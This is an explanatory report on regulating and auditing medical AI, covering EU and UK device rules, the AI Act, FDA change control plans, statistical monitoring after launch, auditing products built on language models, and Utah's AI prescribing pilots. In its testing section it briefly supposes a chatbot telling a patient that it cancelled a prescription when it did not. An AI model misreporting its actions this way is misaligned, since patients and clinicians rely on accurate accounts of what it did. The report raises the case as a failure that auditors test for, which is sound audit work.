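A certificate lasts up to five years. The notified body must audit the company at least once every 12 months and make an unannounced visit at least once every five years. Unannounced visits became an EU requirement after the PIP breast implant scandal, because PIP had known in advance when its auditors would come. During these visits, the auditors also test a sample of the company's products. For software, they could check that the version on sale matches the one in the file and repeat some of the developer's tests.

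A notified body can also run its own tests while it reviews a file, or tell the developer to run more. An assessor worried about thin bleeds could therefore demand a test on them.

The European Commission counts 51 notified bodies designated under the MDR. A regulation adopted in May 2026 sets rules for their quotations and deadlines. According to Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026), the rules do not apply to contracts signed before 25 February 2027, and notified bodies have questioned whether they have the resources to comply. Deadlines will make approvals more predictable, but assessors who are short of time may ask for fewer extra tests.

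### What must developers report after sale, and what are the sanctions?

EU developers must report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days. They must also report trends, and trend reporting is more useful for AI. If less serious incidents become significantly more frequent or severe than predicted in the technical documentation, and this could affect the balance of benefit and risk, the developer must report the increase even if no single incident would have required a report.

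This rule addresses the weakness that Babic and colleagues found in the FDA's reporting form. Suppose a hospital sees 20 patients with bleeding a month and the CT product misses nine bleeds in three months. If the product's sensitivity were still 95%, the chance of it missing nine or more in that period would be only about 0.3%.

The developer could easily overlook the increase, though. If 50 such hospitals used the product, the developer would expect 150 misses in three months, and six extra misses at one hospital would look like chance. To notice the increase, the developer would need hospitals to report their misses and would have to analyse the results hospital by hospital.

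Developers of class IIb and III products also write a safety report every year, and those of class IIa products at least every two years. The report includes sales figures and an estimate of how many people use the product, so the notified body can roughly compare the number of incidents with total use. The FDA's database doesn't include such a total.

National authorities can demand documents and access to the product, and can inspect the developer without notice. Where necessary, they can inspect devices at a hospital. They can order a correction, a recall or an end to sales, and the notified body can suspend or withdraw the certificate. Each country sets its own penalties. In Germany, the maximum administrative fine under the device law is €30,000, although some offences can lead to prison. Losing the certificate would cost most companies far more than the fine.

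The MDR places few duties on hospitals that buy a product, and it does not require a hospital to validate the CT product on its own scans. Some countries have their own rules for hospitals that operate devices.

### What does the AI Act add?

The AI Act applies to AI in all industries and places the strictest duties on high-risk systems. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that these include AI products covered by EU device law and AI that serves as a safety component of such products. The Act also requires that the device need an outside assessment to count as high-risk, so the CT product is high-risk and most class I software is not.

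The Act gives duties to both the developer, which it calls the provider, and the hospital, which it calls the deployer.

| Subject | Developer | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Document the datasets and examine them for bias | Use suitable input data, as far as it controls them |
| Logs | Build software that records events automatically | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Human oversight | Let users understand, override and stop the system | Assign trained people with the authority to act |
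| Monitoring | Collect and analyse data on performance in use | Watch for problems, report risks and suspend use if necessary |

A useful log for the CT product would record the time, the software version and the score for every scan. An auditor could then tell whether a missed bleed scored just below the operating point or whether the product never processed the scan. But the Act does not specify these entries for medical devices, and a hospital that audits the product once a year would need a contract that requires storage for longer than the six months the Act requires.

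The required human oversight is also harder to achieve than it seems, because a radiologist cannot overrule the CT product on a scan that is still unread in the queue.

The Act also requires a notified body to run adequate tests itself if it is not satisfied with the developer's tests. This is the closest EU law comes to a compulsory independent test of a medical AI product. However, it depends on the notified body having doubts, and it happens before the product goes on sale, so it cannot show how the product works in a particular hospital.

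Fines for breaking the high-risk duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. The same limits apply to deployers, but each country decides how far it can fine public bodies, which could include public hospitals.

### When do these duties start?

The AI Act's high-risk duties for medical devices start on 2 August 2028, a date set by an amendment called the Digital Omnibus. European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) reports that members approved the amendment on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and it took effect on 27 July.

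The postponement is one year for devices, because the original Act applied these duties to them from August 2027. MedTech Europe (2026), the industry association, gives the original date as August 2026, which was the date for other high-risk systems.

The other new date, 2 December 2027, applies to uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring. IntuitionLabs' *EU Digital Omnibus* (2026) states that both dates apply to Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Those sections cover both hospitals' and developers' duties, so hospitals also have until August 2028 for the CT product.

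Some devices may fall into both groups. IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"*, which describes an earlier draft with the same dates, notes that Annex III could include some medical devices. The annex lists the triage of emergency patients, so a product that decides which patients in an emergency department see a doctor first could face the earlier deadline, and its developer would be wise to plan for that. A public hospital using the product would also have to assess its effect on people's fundamental rights, which the Act does not require for other medical devices.

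Products already on sale when the duties start are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. If a hospital buys the CT product in 2027, the product might not meet the AI Act's requirements a year later.

Two provisions of the amended Act affect hospitals sooner. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires developers and deployers to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, replacing a stricter duty to ensure that staff understood it well enough. It also extends to hospitals a legal basis for using sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This removes one obstacle to subgroup testing in hospitals but does not require hospitals to carry it out.

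The amendment lets notified bodies already designated under device law assess high-risk AI for 18 months, subject to conditions. To continue after that period ends in late January 2028, they will need a designation under the AI Act. The duties for devices begin six months later, and developers could have trouble finding an assessor shortly before that deadline if many notified bodies apply late.

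### Will medical devices stay under the AI Act?

The AI Act's high-risk duties might never apply directly to medical devices. On 16 December 2025, the European Commission proposed a revision of the device rules that would also move devices from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I. Products in Section A must meet both the Act and their own product law. Most of the Act does not apply directly to products in Section B, and their product law is supposed to include similar requirements instead.

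Parliament supported the same move in the Digital Omnibus negotiations, but the final deal moved only machinery. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) attributes the exemption for industrial AI to German pressure. Device makers now have to seek the change through the revision of the device rules.

That revision is not yet law. Parliament's health committee voted on it on 3 December 2026. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee kept most of the Commission's proposal, with some changes. Parliament and the Council of national governments have equal say, so they must still agree on a text.

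#### The case that two laws duplicate paperwork

MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives the example of a company that makes AI software for detecting cancer in tissue samples. Under the MDR, the company must already show that the software is clinically valid, monitor it after sale and manage its safety throughout its life. The association argues that a separate approval process for the AI would repeat this work "without adding a single meaningful patient safety check".

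The cost is a serious concern, because about 90% of Europe's roughly 38,000 medical technology companies are small or medium-sized. But the AI Act already avoids some of the duplication with device law. A device developer writes one set of technical documentation for both laws, goes through one combined assessment, and reports injuries only under device law. The Digital Omnibus confirms that a developer can use one quality system for both laws, and allows the Commission to limit particular AI Act duties where device law gives equivalent protection. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* points out that these limits apply only if the Commission adopts a specific legal act.

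Developers still have to follow two laws with different terms, and the European standards explaining how to comply with the AI Act are late. Both are good reasons to simplify the process, but weaker reasons to remove the Act's requirements.

#### The case that device law is not enough

Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), published before the Omnibus deal, warned that AI devices in Section B would still be labelled "high-risk" but would not have to meet meaningful high-risk duties. The organisation, which campaigns on access to medicines and patient safety, argued that copying the requirements into device law would not solve this problem.

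The two laws differ on bias, but not enormously. The AI Act explicitly requires developers to examine their data for bias. The MDR requires evidence that a device works for its intended patients, so a careful assessor could already ask for results by age or sex. An explicit duty would make that request depend less on the individual assessor. That duty could also be written into device law. Sebastian Fischer of the notified body TÜV SÜD told RAPS that the proposal would in effect move the AI Act's requirements into the MDR's list of safety requirements.

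The argument is stronger for the duties of hospitals. According to the preamble to the Digital Omnibus, the laws in Section B will eventually include requirements matching Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, which cover a system's design, documentation and logs. Hospitals' duties are in Article 26, which requires them to assign trained staff, watch for problems and suspend a risky product. Moving devices to Section B would remove these duties unless legislators add similar ones to device law. Device law contains little that duplicates them, so removing them would save developers almost nothing.

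A better compromise would combine the developer's paperwork under device law and keep the hospital's duties in force. CPME (2026), which represents European doctors, prefers to keep the current framework unchanged and issue more guidance.

#### Fewer products could need an assessor

The revision could also change which software a notified body must assess. Slides on the proposal, published by the IMDRF (2026), a forum of device regulators, list "proportionate software classification" among the proposal's aims. If a product moved from class IIa to class I, its developer could certify it without a notified body. The product would normally also stop being high-risk under the AI Act, because that status depends on whether it needs an outside assessment.

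After the committee's vote, TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing companies, warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such checks, and MedTech Europe's members pay for them. To judge whether a particular check finds faults, legislators would need to know how often notified bodies have found a serious problem in software that a developer considered ready for sale. This is difficult to study because assessment reports are confidential.

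### What can the UK regulator compel?

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the UK. Great Britain still uses regulations from 2002 that are based on older EU law, while Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules. Under the British regulations, developers can place much decision support software in class I and certify it themselves. Devices in higher classes need a certificate from an approved body, the British equivalent of a notified body. Great Britain also accepts many products with a CE mark.

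The MHRA does not normally review a product's evidence before sale. Developers must register their devices with it, and since June 2025 they have had stricter surveillance duties in Great Britain, including reporting serious incidents and trends. Under the Medicines and Medical Devices Act 2021, the agency can serve notices that require a company to hand over information, correct a breach or stop supplying a device. Ignoring a notice is a criminal offence. The MHRA can also inspect companies and have dangerous devices recalled.

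If hospitals reported that the CT product was missing thin bleeds, the MHRA could demand the developer's test results and stop sales. It could not use these powers to make every hospital validate the product locally, and it does not supervise the reading queue or set night staffing for radiologists. Those matters fall to the hospital and, in England, to the Care Quality Commission, which inspects care providers. England's safety standard for hospitals, DCB0160, covers local risks, but no national body routinely enforces it.

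The MHRA's device powers do not apply to AI without a medical purpose, such as software that only transcribes a conversation word for word. A hospital can still use its contract to require an audit of such software.

### What did the National Commission find?

The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to advise it on new rules. The commission's chair, Alastair Denniston, is one of the researchers who planned the audit of the skin cancer product DERM in Birmingham.

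The commission's call for evidence ran from December 2025 to 2 February 2026 and drew 761 responses. Of those who answered the question about the current framework, 73% did not find it sufficient. The MHRA (2026) reports that most health professionals, care providers and companies wanted "significant reform" but not a complete overhaul. Patients and the public were almost evenly divided, with 34% in favour of significant reform and 35% in favour of a complete overhaul. People chose whether to respond, so these percentages do not represent the whole population.

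Respondents broadly agreed that a single approval is not enough for AI and that someone has to monitor products in use. They also agreed that developers, care providers and clinicians should share responsibility, but disagreed about who should be liable when a patient is harmed. Some chose the clinician who used the product, others the hospital that deployed it, and others the developer. One health professional suggested that liability should depend on who had control, whether they had reasonably relied on the product, and how good the safeguards were. The AMA makes a similar argument in the US.

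#### The recommendations of September 2026

The commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. The table compares the main ones, as described in the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), with current law in Great Britain.

| Subject | Present law | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Going on sale | The developer's own declaration or an approved body's certificate | Staged authorisation, starting under close supervision |
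| Monitoring | The developer's surveillance and reports | Continuous monitoring in real use throughout the product's life |
| Public information | A register with few details, and safety notices | Searchable safety information on each product, including adverse incidents |
| Enforcement | Notices, recalls and prosecution | Stronger powers for the MHRA |
| Telling patients | No general duty in device law | A proportionate way to tell patients when AI plays a part in their care |

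The commission compares staged authorisation to the L-plates on a learner driver's car. In the first stage, the CT product might be used at five hospitals where a radiologist reads every scan within 60 minutes. If each hospital saw 20 patients with bleeding a month, together they would have 200 cases after two months. If the product found 190 of those bleeds, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from 91% to 98%, which might be enough for the next stage.

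Estimates for small groups would be much less precise over the same two months. If a tenth of the patients were aged 85 or over, there would be only 20 cases in that group. Even if the product found the bleeding in all 20, the confidence interval for its miss rate would extend to 17%. The MHRA could let the product advance for most patients while keeping the extra supervision for the oldest.

Staged authorisation would give the regulator evidence it now lacks about how a product performs in real use before it spreads to hundreds of hospitals. The time between stages would also suit an algorithmic audit, because a team could examine every error from the first stage before the second began. But hospitals would have to confirm the diagnoses and report the errors. Jennifer Dixon, head of the Health Foundation, which did research for the commission, said the test would be whether the NHS has the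 capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI at the necessary scale. The shortage of clinical safety officers suggests that it does not yet have them.

The MHRA's full report, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), devotes one of its three chapters to "system-wide responsibility and safe management". This chapter is the hardest for the MHRA to put into practice alone, because its powers over developers do not extend to how hospitals organise care. Giving hospitals enforceable duties would probably require action by the government, NHS England or the Care Quality Commission.

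The commission is advisory. MHRA staff ran its secretariat, and the agency's chief executive chaired one of its working groups. The commission's call for stronger MHRA powers is therefore not wholly independent of the agency, though responses to the call for evidence also support closer monitoring.

None of the recommendations has legal force. When the commission published them, the government and the MHRA promised to consider them and respond formally, but gave no date. A hospital that wants staged use or continuous monitoring currently has to arrange it with the developer.

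## How is a product audited after it changes, or when it is built on a language model?

An audit describes one version of a product, used by particular staff on patients from a particular period. The audit goes out of date when the developer updates the model, the patients or equipment change, or staff start to use the output differently.

An update can change which cases a product misses without changing its sensitivity. Suppose a hospital runs the old and new versions of the hip fracture network on the same 200 X-rays with fractures, and each version misses nine, for a sensitivity of 95.5%. If the old version caught five of the fractures that the new version misses, the earlier error analysis no longer describes the product, and a radiologist should examine those five X-rays first.

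Babic and colleagues distinguish two ways patients can change. In covariate shift, only their characteristics change, for example because a hospital starts treating more very old people. In concept drift, the relationship between those characteristics and the disease changes. This could happen during a flu epidemic, when fever and a fast pulse become weaker signs of sepsis. A hospital can notice covariate shift from the product's inputs, but it needs confirmed diagnoses to recognise concept drift.

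A product can become riskier when staff change how they work, even if the software stays the same. When the hypothetical CT product is new, radiologists might read every unflagged scan within 60 minutes. A year later, the night team might leave those scans until morning. The product's sensitivity would be the same, but each missed bleed would be more dangerous. Another accuracy test would not detect this, so the auditor would have to redo the pathway map and check the reading times.

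### Which changes can a developer make without a new review?

In the United States, a developer normally needs a new FDA review before making a significant change to a device. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA authorise specified changes in advance, as part of its decision on the device. The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). In a webinar on the previous version, FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), agency staff explained that plans are optional and have three parts. The table shows how the three parts apply to the CT product.

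| Part of the plan | What it covers | Invented entry for the CT product |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, and whether it applies everywhere or only at some sites | Retrain the model on more scans with thin bleeds |
| Modification protocol | The data, retraining method, tests, pass marks and release procedure | On unseen scans, sensitivity must rise for thin bleeds and stay at or above 95% overall |
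| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together | More false alarms could delay other urgent scans |

In its December 2024 guidance, the FDA asks developers to keep test data separate from training data and to compare each new version with both the original device and the version just before it. The comparison with the original matters because small losses can add up. If each update is allowed to lose one percentage point of sensitivity, five updates could lower it from 95% to 90% without any of them failing the comparison with the previous version.

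If a change misses its pass mark, the developer should record the failure and not release the change. The developer may test again if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. An auditor should ask how often the developer retested, because a change tested enough times may eventually pass by luck.

FDA staff gave the example of software that highlights possible cancers in images taken with a special drug. The plan allows the developer to make the software faster, provided that sensitivity and specificity stay above set levels. A retrained version that is 20% faster and equally accurate needs no new submission. The developer would have to make a new submission to adapt the software to a different dose of the drug, because the plan did not mention that change.

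A plan also cannot give a product a new purpose. The CT product's developer, for example, could not use its plan to start selling the product as a way to rule out bleeding. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* notes that a plan does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning or unrestricted replacement of the model. The FDA staff explained that a developer that departs from the methods or pass marks in its plan will probably need a new review before releasing the change.

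Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a type of lung scarring, has been through such an update. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* explains that the new version had to meet the sensitivity and specificity targets set for the original. The developer made sure that no patient's data was in both the training set and the test set. It also had to show that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the old one in any of the subgroups it checked. An algorithmic auditor would value this last requirement most, since average performance can improve while performance in one group declines.

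The EU's AI Act has a similar exception. It requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", unless the developer described the change in advance and the first assessment covered it. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the description must be. A vague description could let through changes that nobody properly considered, but if assessors demanded too much detail, developers would have little reason to write one.

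Neither system requires hospitals to repeat their own tests. A version that passes tests on the developer's scans may still need a different operating point at a particular hospital, as the hip fracture network did at Stanford.

### How often do developers use these plans?

Few AI devices have a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) covers AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 43 of the 794 devices (5.4%) had a plan.

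Dabek and colleagues call this a possible missed opportunity to improve devices. Timing may partly explain it, because the FDA issued its first final guidance only in December 2024. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 34 radiology devices with plans by April 2026, 22 of which the FDA had cleared in 2025. Some developers may also not intend to make significant changes. For a product without a plan, an auditor can ask the developer for its record of each update and its reasons for deciding that the update did not need a new review.

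The public learns only part of what the plans contain. Dabek and colleagues looked for public information on four elements of each plan: the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and how the company would notify users. According to Eglovitch, 72% of the 43 plans had public information on all four. Of the plans with notification arrangements, 70% relied on new labelling or instructions, and 30% included writing to users directly. Radiologists seldom reread a manual, so a hospital should ask the developer to write to the person responsible for the product.

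More seriously, the radiology review found that none of the public summaries described continuous performance monitoring or specified how far performance would have to fall before the developer retrained the model. The companies may have given the FDA these details, but hospitals cannot see them.

### Can a hospital tell that a product is getting worse?

To measure sensitivity in use, a hospital compares the product's output with confirmed diagnoses. The precision of the result depends on the number of patients who have the disease:

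standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*),

where *p* is the true sensitivity and *n* is the number of confirmed cases. If the hip fracture network's true sensitivity is 95.5%, a hospital with 140 confirmed fractures in a period has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. A hospital with 10 has one of about 6.6 points.

Suppose the true sensitivity then falls to 90%. This 5.5-point decline is about three standard errors at the large hospital and less than one at the small one. The table shows what happens if each hospital investigates whenever the network misses an unusual number of fractures.

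| | 140 fractures | 10 fractures |
|---|---|---|
| Expected misses at 95.5% sensitivity | 6.3 | 0.45 |
| Expected misses at 90% sensitivity | 14 | 1 |
| Number of misses that triggers an investigation | 11 | 2 |
| Chance of a false alarm in one period | 5% | 7% |
| Chance of noticing the fall to 90% in one period | 84% | 26% |

A different trigger would not help the small hospital much. If it investigated every miss, it would notice the decline 65% of the time but have a false alarm in 37% of periods. If it waited for three misses, it would notice the decline only 7% of the time.

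The large hospital also has to allow for repeated testing. As with a hard stop threshold, a small chance of a false alarm each month adds up to a large chance over a year. Statisticians have designed tests that spread the permitted risk of a false alarm over all the planned checks.

#### Pooling results

The small hospital could collect data for longer, but it would need 14 periods to reach 140 fractures. If each period is three months, that takes three and a half years. Alternatively, 14 hospitals of that size could pool their results and reach 140 fractures in one period.

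Pooling works well for a fault that affects every site, such as a bad software update, but poorly for a fault at one site. Suppose the network's sensitivity falls to 75% at one of the 14 hospitals, perhaps because of a new X-ray machine, and stays at 95.5% at the others. The pooled count would reach 11 misses only about 21% of the time, while the affected hospital would have a 76% chance of noticing the fault from its own count.

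Hospitals therefore need both counts, although this will cause some false alarms. If all 14 investigated whenever they had two misses, at least one would have a false alarm in about 65% of periods even if the network were working normally. A shared team could do a quick first check, such as looking at the missed films and asking whether anyone had changed the equipment.

The hospitals must also record the software version and operating point, and they must define a confirmed fracture the same way. Otherwise, a difference between two sites might only reflect how they counted.

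#### Using weaker labels

Confirmed diagnoses are slow to collect, so a hospital might use radiologists' ordinary reports instead to get more cases sooner. But these reports can hide a decline in the network's sensitivity if radiologists miss the same fractures as the network. Suppose the network misses 14 of 140 fractures, and the reports miss seven of those 14 but no others. The hospital would count only 133 fractures, of which the network found 126. It would calculate a sensitivity of 94.7%, close to the original figure, although the true sensitivity had fallen to 90%.

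A better use of the reports is to decide which cases to check. The hospital could get a second reading or a later scan for every case where the software and the radiologist disagree, and for a random sample of cases where they agree, in case both missed a fracture.

A hospital can run some checks without diagnoses, by comparing the ages of its patients, the settings of its scanners and the software's scores with those from the last audit. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls for separate statistical tests for changes in the data and for worse performance, using methods that need few labels. It describes current monitoring as often manual and sporadic, and cites a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for surveillance after launch.

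Testing the inputs separately from the model's performance is sensible because either can change without the other. A new scanner may produce slightly brighter images that the model handles well, and performance can fall while the inputs look the same. A small hospital can use a test of the inputs to decide when to collect more diagnoses, but it still needs those diagnoses to measure performance.

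### What could auditors learn from drug safety monitoring?

Regulators face a similar problem with drugs. Trials before approval usually have no more than about 3,000 participants, which is too few to reveal rare side effects. So doctors, patients and companies keep reporting suspected reactions for as long as people take the drug. This is called pharmacovigilance. In 2021, Embi proposed the name algorithmovigilance for the equivalent monitoring of algorithms in health care.

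In *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024) propose periodic reports on each product, like those drug companies already produce for their drugs, with results from new hospitals and later periods. Anyone in contact with a product, including patients, could report a suspected error. Each error report would describe the patient, the harm, the software version, the hardware, other connected systems and the events that led up to the error. Hospitals would use the same terms to make their reports comparable.

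Investigators would then look for the cause. Doctors who suspect a drug can stop the treatment to see whether the reaction goes away, and sometimes restart it to see whether the reaction returns. Investigators can test software without risk to the patient by rerunning the same scan, then replacing one component at a time. If the CT product misses a bleed on the original scan but finds it when the investigator skips image compression, the compression is the likely cause. Balendran and colleagues warn that a hospital that monitors performance without investigating causes may switch off a product it could have repaired.

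Finally, each product would have a public table of known errors, sorted by seriousness and frequency, with separate versions for doctors and patients. Drug leaflets use fixed terms for frequency, from "very common" (at least 1 in 10 patients) to "very rare" (fewer than 1 in 10,000).

The comparison with drugs has limits. A tablet contains the same substance from year to year, but a year of error reports on software may cover four versions, and a fault in the first may be irrelevant to the last. Reports also do not include how many cases a product handled correctly, as the FDA's experience with adverse event reports shows. Developers could address both problems by publishing the number of cases each version processed. Algorithmovigilance is still mainly a proposal, and a reporting system would add work for hospital staff who already leave many software problems unreported.

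### What changes when the product is built on a language model?

A language model generates text in response to other text. Medical products use such models to write notes from recorded consultations, answer patients' questions or take actions such as renewing a prescription. Methods for auditing these products are less developed. Of the 58 documents on system integration audits that Davis and colleagues reviewed, only 17 (29.3%) covered general-purpose, generative or multimodal systems. Auditors can still use the five stages of the medical algorithmic audit, but several stages need changes.

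#### Scoping and mapping

A chatbot's intended use may be as broad as "supports clinicians with medical questions", and no auditor can test everything staff might ask. The hospital can instead approve a list of tasks, such as summarising a discharge letter, and audit each one separately. It can also list tasks the product must refuse, such as calculating a dose for a child, and test whether it refuses them.

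The developer can limit what the product can do. A tool that selects one of ten approved treatments is much easier to audit than one that can write any prescription, even if both use the same language model.

Mapping works much as before, but the list of possible failures is different. Suppose a patient says her father had a heart attack. Software that writes notes might leave this out, record that she had the heart attack herself, or add chest pain she never mentioned. Each error has different consequences, so each needs its own entry in the FMEA.

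The map also has to include the company that supplies the underlying model. That company may update the model without telling the hospital, or stop supplying it. Davis and colleagues describe how Belo, an Argentine finance start-up, lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning. The interruption affected more than 60 accounts, and Belo could appeal only through an online form. A clinic that relied on software to write its notes would need a plan for working without it.

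#### Collecting artefacts

This stage of the audit changes most when a product is built on a language model. The company that sells the medical product may know too little about the data behind the model to write a full datasheet. Davis and colleagues note that such companies may be held responsible for failures even though they have little control over the model. It is also unclear how much they can modify a model before they take on additional duties under the EU's AI Act.

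The auditor can collect other records: the exact version of the model, the developer's standing instructions to it, the documents it can search, and any filters on its answers. A small change to the instructions can alter every output, so the instructions, like the model, need version numbers and test results. The hospital should also keep a sample of inputs and original outputs, with suitable privacy protection.

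#### Testing

Sensitivity and specificity require a right answer for each case, but two doctors can write different notes about the same consultation, and both notes can be good. The auditor therefore needs written scoring rules. For example, the note must contain every drug, dose and allergy that the patient mentioned, and nothing unsupported by the recording. Two clinicians should score some notes independently to test whether the rules are clear enough for them to agree.

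Another language model can score thousands of notes quickly. An auditor who uses one should compare a sample of its scores with clinicians' scores, since it may overlook the same mistakes as the model that wrote the notes.

A language model can also give different answers to the same question. If it makes a dangerous mistake in 10% of attempts at a case, a single test has a 90% chance of missing the mistake. With ten attempts, the chance of missing it falls to 35%. This variation also complicates an investigation after an incident, because a correct answer on a second attempt does not mean the fault has gone.

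Subgroup testing remains useful, though the groups may differ from those for an X-ray product. For software that listens to consultations, they could include patients who have strong accents, have speech difficulties or use an interpreter. In adversarial tests, an auditor might reword a question or add an irrelevant detail to see whether the advice changes.

If a product can take actions, the auditor has to check those actions as well as its text. A chatbot might tell a patient that it has cancelled a prescription when it hasn't. The safest way to test this is in a copy of the hospital's system with invented patients.

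#### Reflection

Often neither the hospital nor the developer of the medical product can retrain the underlying model, but they can change its instructions, add a filter, remove a task or require a person to approve each output. They can also keep a fixed set of test cases and rerun it whenever the supplier changes the model. A contract that lets the hospital stay on one version until it has tested the next would keep the audit's results valid for longer.

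### What have evaluations of these products found?

Tests of software that writes clinical notes show how much an error rate depends on what the researchers count. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), clinicians checked 450 generated notes against transcripts of the consultations. A hallucination was a sentence that the transcript did not support. An error was "major" if, left uncorrected, it could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

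Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained hallucinations, and 84 of these were major. There were only 450 notes, so as many as 19% of them could have contained a major hallucination. The notes also left out 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts, and about a sixth of these omissions were major. The figures combine 18 experiments with different instructions and methods, some of which worked much better than others, so they are not the error rate of any product in use.

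*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025) tested two commercial products in real appointments by randomly assigning 238 doctors to use one of them or neither. The doctors said that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", and the researchers recorded one mild safety event. These results are reassuring about severe harm over a short period, but they don't provide an error rate, because the doctors could report only the mistakes they noticed and nobody compared every note with a recording.

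*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied AI Consult, a tool that checks a clinician's decisions during a visit and warns of possible mistakes, in 39,849 visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi. Independent doctors rated a sample of visits without an answer key, which is another way to handle the lack of a single right answer. Clinicians who had the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those who did not.

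This study measured whether staff make fewer mistakes with the product than without it, which is what hospitals most want to know. It did not find a clear difference in how many patients felt better afterwards. OpenAI supplied the underlying model, GPT-4o, and helped carry out the study, so an independent repeat would be valuable. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-4o. A clinic that uses the same tool with a newer model would probably get better answers, but it would need a new test to find out which mistakes remain.

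### Utah's acne pilot: an audit schedule set by a state

On 5 October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI product from Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the product is for adults, covers only topical treatments and excludes severe acne. The software uses photographs of the face and structured medical information to select from treatment plans the company approved in advance.

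The state and the company agreed on three stages of review by a doctor, as *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) also reports. The last column shows how much the reviewers could conclude if they had found no serious errors by the end of each stage.

| Stage | Review | Highest serious error rate still compatible with no errors found (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
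| First 100 patients | A doctor approves every prescription before the patient gets it | 3.6% |
| Up to the 500th patient | The AI prescribes, and a doctor reviews the decisions every day | 0.7% |
| Later patients | A doctor reviews a sample every week | Depends on the size of the sample |

(ASCO AI in Oncology describes the second stage as covering 500 patients, so it may end at the 600th patient instead.)

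Under this schedule, supervision is closest when people know least about the product. The 100 patients in the first stage are enough to find common mistakes but not rare ones. If 1 in 200 prescriptions were dangerous, there would be a 61% chance that the first stage included none.

Weekly samples are a much weaker check. Suppose the AI writes 200 prescriptions a week, a doctor reviews 20 of them at random, and a new fault affects 1% of prescriptions. The doctor would have about an 18% chance of seeing a faulty prescription in any given week. Finding the fault would take between five and six weeks on average, and about 11 patients would have received a faulty prescription by then. This schedule may be acceptable for a mild skin cream, but it would be too loose for a blood thinner.

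Nolla Health says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the product's recommendations in real cases. This figure is hard to interpret without the number of cases and the reasons for disagreement. Two doctors may reasonably prefer different creams, so some disagreements could be harmless. A doctor who sees the AI's suggestion first may also accept it too readily. An auditor could ask doctors to choose a treatment before they see the suggestion, and could ask patients about side effects some weeks later.

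The reviewers are not fully independent either, because the company's chief medical adviser is one of the doctors overseeing the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) allows an outside check, since auditors vetted by the state can receive data without patients' identities. It also bars the company from using its terms of service to avoid liability for harm caused by the AI's output.

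That clause addresses a criticism of an earlier Utah pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions. According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, thinks Doctronic's contract was unclear about the company's responsibility if a prescribing error injured a patient.

Accounts of Doctronic's review schedule differ. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes immediate review for the first 250 patients and later review for the next 1,000. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and then a random sample of about 10%. Counting by drug class is safer because the AI could otherwise pass the first stage with 250 blood pressure prescriptions, then start renewing antidepressants before a doctor had checked any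 of those renewals.

After five months, Doctronic's AI had generally agreed with the doctors who reviewed it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The sample was small and the doctors worked for the company, but the state has begun an independent review.

State approval also does not settle whether a product meets federal requirements. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones. She asked whether Nolla Health's product is a medical device and, if so, whether the company had the FDA's permission to market it.

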